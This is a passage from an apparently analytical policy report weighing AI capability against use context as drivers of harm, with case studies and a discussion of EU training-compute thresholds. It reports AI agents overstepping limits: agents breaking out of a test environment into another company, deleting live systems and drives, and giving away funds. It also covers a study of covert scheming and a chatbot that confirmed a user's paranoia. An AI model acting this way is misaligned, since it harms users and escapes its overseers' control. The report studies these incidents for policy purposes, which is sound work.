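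The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. So the system where the old version scored 0.65 gained at least 0.17, and the one where it scored 0.84 gained at most 0.08. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. For this program, a better model changed accuracy about as much as a move between hospitals did, and it helped most at the system where the old version had done worst.

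Large differences remained between the systems using the new version:

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. A provider can't fix this by specifying a single cut-off in the instructions.

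Two other things changed along with the model. All four systems tuned the new version on their own patients, so part of the improvement came from fitting the program to the setting. Clinicians also saw the new version's alerts and may have ordered more antibiotics and cultures because of them. The study's definition of sepsis includes those orders, so the alerts could have made the new version look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

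The change in harm is unknown, because Wong and colleagues didn't design the study to measure deaths or other outcomes. The closest measure is the burden of false alarms. To find one true case, staff had to check about 7 to 14 flagged patients with the old version and about 4 to 8 with the new one.

Evidence from other upgrades uses measures closer to harm but has worse controls. ChatGPT gave fewer undesired responses about self-harm after GPT-5 arrived, which suggests that a better model did less harm in the same product. But OpenAI supplied those figures, and it had changed the model's safety training as well as its capability. Injury reports about the sinus navigation device rose after its AI update, but without a count of operations, they don't show whether the injury rate rose.

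### Waymo on city streets and on freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a measure of total use that most AI products lack. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company takes its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require and the human ones from police records. It raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes and weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It publishes the underlying data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

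The city figures compare the same driving system in different places:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

The human rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is only 1.7 times its lowest. Police may record injuries more thoroughly in some cities than in others, which would exaggerate the spread for human drivers. Still, Waymo's rate varied less between cities than one might expect if harm depended mainly on the setting.

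None of these figures covers freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway driving in May 2026 after several cars entered stretches closed for construction. Waymo recalled its software and updated it to handle closures better. At the end of July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company's cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

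On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). That month another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles blocking traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the construction incident happened despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo told ABC News that there were no injuries or collisions. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

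The comparison involves the same company and driving system on two kinds of road, with higher speeds and construction crews on the freeways. The software version also differed, because the 82% figure pools every version since the service began. The safety measures differed too, since the street figure counts injuries, while the state acted on events that the OECD's definitions would class as hazards. So the case can't show that Waymo's cars injure more people per mile on freeways than on streets. It does show that a good record in one setting didn't prevent repeated dangerous mistakes in another. California responded by restricting where the cars could drive, without banning them.

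The summer recall also upgraded the cars while their setting stayed the same. They still entered closures afterward, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed before and after the update.

### Covert and open persuasion

A randomised experiment can remove many of the other differences between settings. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters from three US states to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified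 chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert effect on that measure could be zero.

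The tenfold gap between 0.034 and 0.36 combines a factor of about two from lower exposure with a factor of about five from a weaker effect on those exposed. Many people in the covert group never heard the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform after the first five weeks to create more openings. Being in that group raised the share who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on the people who heard it because of their assignment, which is about a fifth of 0.36. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one.

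This is a strong comparison because the participants came from the same pool and the subject was the same, but two things differed besides the users' situation. The covert chatbot was instructed to raise the subject only in passing, while the open one was instructed to argue. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some covert conversations took place weeks before the final survey. In a separate test on the platform, a conversation about social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. Fading on that scale could explain part of the gap but not most of it.

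A lack of capability doesn't seem to explain the weak covert effect. The platform ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in another survey experiment, one open conversation with either model moved opinion on basic income substantially, by 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek and 0.82 for Claude. With the setting held fixed, Claude's effect was about 1.5 times as large as DeepSeek's, although the margins of error overlap. The gap between covert and open persuasion was tenfold, which suggests that the setting mattered more than the choice of model. But both models are strong, and a much weaker one might have persuaded nobody in either setting.

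These numbers all measure influence, not harm. Changing someone's mind about a welfare policy doesn't injure them, and Velez and colleagues point out only that shifts this small could matter in a close election. So the experiment is good evidence about how a setting limits what a model can do to people, but only indirect evidence about harm.

### Companion chatbots and Grok's images

Companion chatbots present a language model as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They use the same general kind of model as office assistants, but people may talk to them for months about loneliness or romance, and some of these users are children. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, died by suicide. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly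 for failing to check users' ages. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s.

Companion chatbots differ from office assistants in their product and users, but also in their safety training and filters, and a lawsuit doesn't establish what caused the harm. The comparison also lacks a count of conversations for either kind of product. General assistants have failed in similar ways, as the ChatGPT figures on self-harm show. These cases are a good reason to worry about children using companions, but they are weak evidence that companions do more harm per conversation than other chatbots. Character.AI's age limit might allow a better test, since the company could keep the model the same and compare how often teenage users were in crisis before and after the limit.

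The Grok case was much larger. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the end of December 2025, X users began asking it to edit photos that other people had posted, often to show women in bikinis or less, and Grok published the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. In January 2026 X limited the feature to paying users, then announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in the UK and the EU opened investigations the same month.

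An image generator has to be fairly good to edit a photo convincingly, so capability was a necessary part of this harm. But other companies had image generators that could do the same. X made one available to anybody who could reply to a stranger's photo, with weak limits on what it would edit and an audience for the result. Public posting, easy access and weak filters were all present at once, so the case can't show which mattered most. A company can add filters and access limits without changing what a model can do, so the number of images probably depended more on X's choices as provider and deployer than on how capable Grok was.

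## Checking which harms rise with capability

The harms examined so far happen often enough to count. The argument for regulating capability mostly concerns harms too rare or too new to appear in any record. Past incidents alone can't settle that argument, because if it is right, the records will look reassuring until a model becomes capable of something worse.

### The case for regulating frontier models

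*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made this argument about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users keep finding new abilities after its release. Misuse is hard to prevent once a model is available, and the model can spread beyond its developer's control through theft, open release or imitation. Its abilities are also present in every use. The paper proposed safety standards, a register of frontier models, and powers for regulators to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

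Much of this was a forecast in 2023, but the current argument relies more on what models have already done. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. The organisations used it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the law to require developers to assess dangerous abilities before release and base access on the results, and Anthropic did something close to this voluntarily.

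A model can also do harm before anyone deploys it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during testing. According to Carrier Management (2026), the breach took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. There was no customer or intended purpose, so a list of regulated uses would probably have missed it. But the setting also contributed, because OpenAI was running the models without their usual safeguards, expecting them to stay inside an isolated test environment, and they got out.

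### Three ways capability could matter

Capability can make a harm possible, change how often it happens, or raise the worst case. Each of these needs different evidence.

If capability makes a harm possible, the harm should be absent with weaker models and appear with stronger ones. But the ability required may be quite narrow. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice needs a program that copies voices, but the program doesn't need other abilities, such as writing software. Someone who makes fake nude images needs an image generator. The eight deepfake programs that Abraham and colleagues used to estimate exposure are on a public code-sharing site, so restricting frontier models wouldn't remove them. A threshold for general capability would mostly miss harms like these.

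To test whether capability changes the rate of harm, an analyst needs to compare harms per use across several models in the same setting. The rate can fall as well as rise. For example, the sepsis alerts raised fewer false alarms after an upgrade.

The worst case is much harder to study, because a rare, extreme loss may change the average only slightly. Suppose two models each cause one $100 loss per 1,000 uses, and the stronger one also causes a $1 billion loss once per 100 billion uses on average. The average loss per use is 10 cents for the weaker model and 11 cents for the stronger one. A study of a million uses of each would almost certainly find no difference, and even after 10 billion uses there would be about a 90% chance that the billion-dollar loss had never happened.

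### Software flaws

Cybersecurity has one of the best public records for checking whether a dangerous ability leads to more harm. Companies and researchers contribute to a shared catalogue of newly found software flaws, which can let attackers in. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13, against 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck credits AI with helping to find most of them (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes the increase to cleared backlogs, more security notices from GitHub and the growing amount of software.

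Attackers are known to have used about 1.4% of the new flaws. That share has been steady this year, but the total is growing fast, so the number of attacked flaws is too. VulnCheck's list of flaws with evidence of attacks had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) reported for all of 2025. Google's count is much stricter. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers found 141 flaws disclosed and attacked between January and August, compared with 127 in all of the previous year. Converted to yearly rates, both counts are about 1.7 or 1.8 times their 2025 levels.

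Most of the increase seems to have come after June. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly attacked flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous half-year, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. He concluded that the evidence so far didn't justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery, but warned that evidence of attacks often arrives months late. If the two counts use the same rules, about 870 more flaws joined the list in the next four and a half months, more than double the earlier monthly pace. VulnCheck may also have been watching for attacks more closely. The company sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has some interest in the message that most flaws don't matter.

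The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure of harm. When defenders use AI to find and publish thousands of minor flaws, the share falls even if attackers do as much damage as before. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure, but a flaw used against one company counts the same as one used against 10,000.

Attacks also seem to be getting faster. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of this drop may come from a jump in the number of new flaws. After such a jump, a larger share of known flaws is recent, so the typical attacked flaw is younger even if attackers are no quicker.

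Flaws found with AI don't appear to be unusually dangerous. Garrity checked 1,061 of them against the list of attacked flaws and found 14 on it, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, which includes the overall figure. This comparison concerns who found the flaw, so it can't show whether attackers used AI to exploit it.

The surge is also weak evidence about frontier models in particular. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 of the year's flaws by November 9, less than half a percent, while most came from a wide range of researchers and companies searching code with AI tools. That suggests the effect depends heavily on how widely AI tools are used as well as on what the best model can do.

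Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The small number of published flaws from Project Glasswing is consistent with the unclear gain in finding flaws. It can't test the jump in exploiting them, because Anthropic kept the model away from most potential attackers. An absence of attacks could therefore mean that the restriction worked, not that it was unnecessary.

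In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If its users carry out few attacks, the count alone can't show whether that is because the model is less dangerous than feared or because the safeguards work.

Setting matters here as well. Software for managing websites accounted for a third of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026. The US cybersecurity agency decides how quickly federal agencies must fix a flaw by asking whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. The first question depends on the setting, so the same flaw can be urgent in one office and trivial in another.

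### Persuasion

A model that can out-argue people might be useful for fraud or propaganda. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted about something non-political.

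| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. Before the second attempt, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

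Most of the AI's lead came from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This limit, which a deployer could set in a product, reduced the AI's effect by about 30% without changing the models' abilities. The remaining effect was as large as that of some of the best debaters in the world.

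More capable models seem to persuade better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that persuasiveness rose with the amount of computation used in training, though the computation figures for several commercial models were estimates. Training a model specifically to persuade also made it substantially more persuasive. A provider can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it more capable overall, and a rule based on overall capability wouldn't capture that increase.

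Like the covert-persuasion results, these numbers measure influence, not harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds of claim were about equally associated with persuasion. The models varied widely in accuracy, so how much false belief they spread would depend on which model a campaign chose and how it instructed it.

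The effect also fades. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants were paid for the original conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that much attention, and in the covert-persuasion experiment the effect was much weaker when the argument came up only in passing. So capability clearly raises the effect of one conversation, but the total influence depends on how many such conversations take place, which the setting largely determines.

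### Agents

An AI agent can delete files, send money or change a live website, so its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases where a model appeared to act against its users' wishes or hide what it was doing. Scheming means doing both, by secretly pursuing goals the user or developer doesn't share. They collected posts from X that included screenshots or links to conversations, used language models to score the evidence, and removed duplicates. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic.

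Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold. Several companies released more capable agents in those months, which may explain part of the rise. But more people were also using agents, and there is no count of agent sessions from which to calculate an incident rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations and that X users are a skewed sample.

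Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. In the more serious cases, a coding agent destroyed the systems behind a website along with two and a half years of student work, and another wiped a whole drive when its user asked it to clear a cache. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for far less. Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after the company's own coding agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment.

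According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, poor judgement may explain these losses better than scheming does, since a model that misreads an instruction or fails to foresee the result can do the same damage without any hidden aim. If so, a more capable agent might have avoided them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, likewise treat such mistakes as only the final cause of an incident. Earlier causes include choices in training and the conditions of use, such as giving an agent more access than its task requires.

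Access can reverse the apparent effect of capability. In this invented example, a weak agent wipes data once in 10,000 sessions, but its owner lets it touch only test files worth $100. A better agent wipes data once in 50,000 sessions, so its owner gives it live data worth $10,000. The average loss per session rises from 1 cent to 20 cents, although the better agent makes a fifth as many mistakes. With the same access, the weak agent would lose $1 per session. A forecast of total losses should include the extra access, because people trust better agents with more. Somebody choosing between a rule on models and a rule on access should hold access fixed, and here that comparison favours the rule on access.

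Access doesn't explain every severe case. The most serious allegation in the collection comes from a lawsuit linking a chatbot to a murder-suicide. The chatbot allegedly confirmed a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs over many conversations, which it could do without access to files or money.

Reports of what an agent could do can also inflate the count. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates actual harm from demonstrated ability. It counts a coding agent's deletion of a company's live database in 2025 as harm. When researchers showed that Microsoft's office assistant could leak private data, it recorded a demonstration because no harm to a customer was documented. Demonstrations are evidence that a harm is possible, but they don't show how often it occurs.

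### What a record without catastrophes can show

Catastrophic harm from a frontier model is the main worry behind capability rules, but no such event is on record. Supporters of these rules can rightly object that use context therefore can't have been shown to predict catastrophes better than capability does. If the count is zero in every setting and for every model, removing either factor from a regression leaves the predictions unchanged.

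A few years without a catastrophe also do little to distinguish a low rate of catastrophe from a much lower one. If catastrophes occurred at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be e^(−3r). That chance is 5% at an average of one a year, 86% at one every 20 years, and 99.7% at one every 1,000 years. Someone who initially thought the last two rates equally likely would give the lower one only a 54% probability after three years without a catastrophe. This calculation assumes a steady rate, whereas the argument for capability rules is that the rate will rise as models improve.

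Three years without a catastrophe can neither confirm nor refute a rate of one every 20 years, and an untested forecast doesn't show that capability predicts catastrophes better than context does. Forecasters may also disagree about which setting would matter most, such as a laboratory, a power grid or a developer's own test environment.

Expert assessments provide some evidence on which harms rise with capability. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.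 It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

If METR is right, the risk will grow as models improve unless safeguards improve too, so capability matters to the worst case. But METR was judging events that haven't happened, and it wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Monitoring is part of the use context, so the review is a reason to track both context and capability.

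Forecasts about capability would deserve more trust if they included smaller events that people could check within a year. Forecasters of software flaws already do this. Computer Weekly reports that FIRST, an association of security teams, expected about 60,000 new flaws in 2026 and gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000. If the average pace up to mid-November continues, the year will end with about 115,000. Several results in a row this near the edge of the forecast range would prove the method wrong, but one doesn't. AI developers could publish similar odds for, say, how many times their monitors will catch an agent exceeding its permissions in the next six months, and outsiders with access to the logs could score those forecasts.

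## Testing training compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators who worry about the worst harms want to find the most capable models early, ideally before anyone can use them. Capability tests come too late for this because they require a trained model. But a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to reserve thousands of chips in advance.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several other reasons for using compute. Outside experts can check the figure without seeing a company's trade secrets. A company that cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rules mostly apply to companies that can afford to comply.

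Compute is also hard to hide. Regulators could use cloud companies' records, keep a register of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and investigate models that score suspiciously well for their declared compute. But Erben and colleagues doubt that thorough checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements, so a determined developer might still hide some of its compute.

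### Two ways to estimate compute

The hardware method counts what the chips did:

compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for the results of earlier calculations. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of that:

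16,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to estimate. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, so the same number of chips and training days could correspond to anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method uses the size of the model and of its training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

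Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 6 × 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

This formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many developers instead build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. If an eighth of the parameters in the example were active, the total would be 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the model would be just as large.

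The formula also leaves out the work of relating the words in a text to each other, which grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. But the formula can be far off when training involves other kinds of computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

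If the two worked examples described the same model, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues found the same average gap across 23 models with enough published information to use both methods. They suggest requiring developers to report both estimates and taking the geometric mean, which here is about 6 × 10^25. A large gap between the two could be a sign that a developer left something out.

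Both methods put this model far above 10^25, so their disagreement matters only for models near the threshold. The EU accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

### What counts towards the total

The counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

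Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. It also includes generating private training data with another model. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a separate model that scores the answers.

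Later training by the same company adds to the total, because the Commission treats all of a provider's work after pre-training begins as part of one model's life. A model released with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would cross the threshold if the company's updates used another 1.5 × 10^24.

The rule is different for a company that modifies another company's model. It generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model classed as having systemic risk.

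Few companies modify models on this scale, as the Commission acknowledges. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning, a quarter as much as it used on pre-training. The one-third rule didn't apply to DeepSeek because it was training its own model, but another company could have made the same large improvement in R1's abilities without becoming the model's provider.

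The guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than this to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. A developer can show that its model is an exception. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. The 10^23 figure concerns the range of tasks a model can do, and a model above it isn't necessarily dangerous.

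### From compute to capability to harm

A compute threshold helps to prevent harm only if compute tracks capability and capability tracks harm. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that compute has a correlation of 0.8 with capability and capability has a correlation of 0.3 with harm. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. If compute is related to harm only through capability, its correlation with harm is the product of the two:

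0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

To see what this means in practice, take two models at random. If the measurements follow bell curves, the model that is higher on one measure is also higher on the other with a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. The model with more compute is then the more capable one about 80% of the time, but it does more harm only about 58% of the time, which is a little better than tossing a coin. A perfect test of capability would raise that to only 60%.

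In this example, a regulator would gain almost nothing by replacing compute with a better measure of capability, because capability is weakly correlated with harm. If that correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.3, a perfect test of capability would help more, raising the figure from about 72% to 80%.

The product rule fails if compute is related to harm other than through capability. If the models with the most training compute also have the widest reach, the correlation between compute and total harm will be higher than 0.24. Rich developers may also spend more on safeguards, which would lower the correlation. For accidents, which a better model may prevent, the correlation between capability and harm could be −0.3. The correlation between compute and harm would then be −0.24, and a compute threshold would tend to select the safer models. An average correlation is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes,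 which are the main reason for having a threshold.

Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute correlates strongly with how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Compute correlates only weakly with average scores over many tasks, and it doesn't reliably predict the score on any single task. The figure of 0.8 may therefore be about right for word prediction, but it is probably too high for a specific dangerous skill such as breaking into computers.

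There is much less evidence linking capability to harm. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is a weak test because it covers only about three months, doesn't measure attacks on companies, and involves a model with safeguards against misuse. But it is one of the few attempts to measure harm to the public before and after a more capable model arrived.

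### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a September report for Epoch AI, used five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill to estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

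The rate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a roughly 24-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a threefold fall on another.

These figures are for the cost of using models, not training them, and cheaper chips account for some of the fall, so they don't show that the training compute for a given ability also falls 13-fold a year. The two are related, though, because a model that is cheap to run usually has few active parameters and so needs less compute to train on the same amount of data.

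Even a much slower fall would matter. If the training compute needed for a given ability dropped threefold a year (a hypothetical rate), an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A company could then build a model with that ability using a twenty-seventh of the threshold amount.

Distillation makes this easier. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent" model, and the student gains some of the parent's abilities. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent toward the student's total. The model with 6 × 10^11 parameters from the earlier example took about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Using it to generate 10^12 tokens of private training data would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 2 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens, including the parent's, would take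 another 1.2 × 10^24. The student's total would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, although making it this way requires a parent far above the threshold.

How much a distilled model can learn from its parent is less clear. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68% after training on high-quality synthetic data, with only about 2% more compute. Earlier models needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that test. But small models still seem less flexible than large ones when a problem requires reasoning across several subjects. A distilled model may therefore match its parent on a test but not in general, and a regulator would need to know whether the harm in question depends on the tested skill or on general capability.

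Developers also now get better results by using more compute when a model is running. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, so the same trained model can do more with more time. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

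A training compute threshold can't account for how long a model works on a problem, which the customer may decide after the developer has finished training it. A customer who pays for an hour of reasoning may get an ability that doesn't show up in a one-minute test. What a model can do therefore depends partly on its setting, so capability and use context are less separate than a law based on training compute implies.

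### The case for and against compute thresholds

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators can use training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a developer needs. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

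Hooker's criticism has held up well, since reasoning models became common only after she made it. But Heim and Koessler's fairly modest claim has held up too. According to Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build bigger models rather than to spend less, so very high compute is still a sign that a model may be among the most capable. Low compute is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

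Abilities at the frontier soon reach open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several performance measures. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Some of the larger open models may have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, so this lag doesn't show how many capable models a threshold misses. But it does mean that a regulator who finds a dangerous ability at the frontier may have only a few months before the public can download a model that has it.

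Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. They describe two ways compute thresholds could fail. Developers might stop enlarging their models and instead improve existing ones with further training that uses little compute, which would make compute almost useless as a filter. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. Efficiency could also improve faster than compute grows, which they considered the more pressing problem. Few people outside the leading companies could detect this quickly, because experiments at the scale of the largest models are too expensive for most researchers.

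### Whether to change the 10^25 figure

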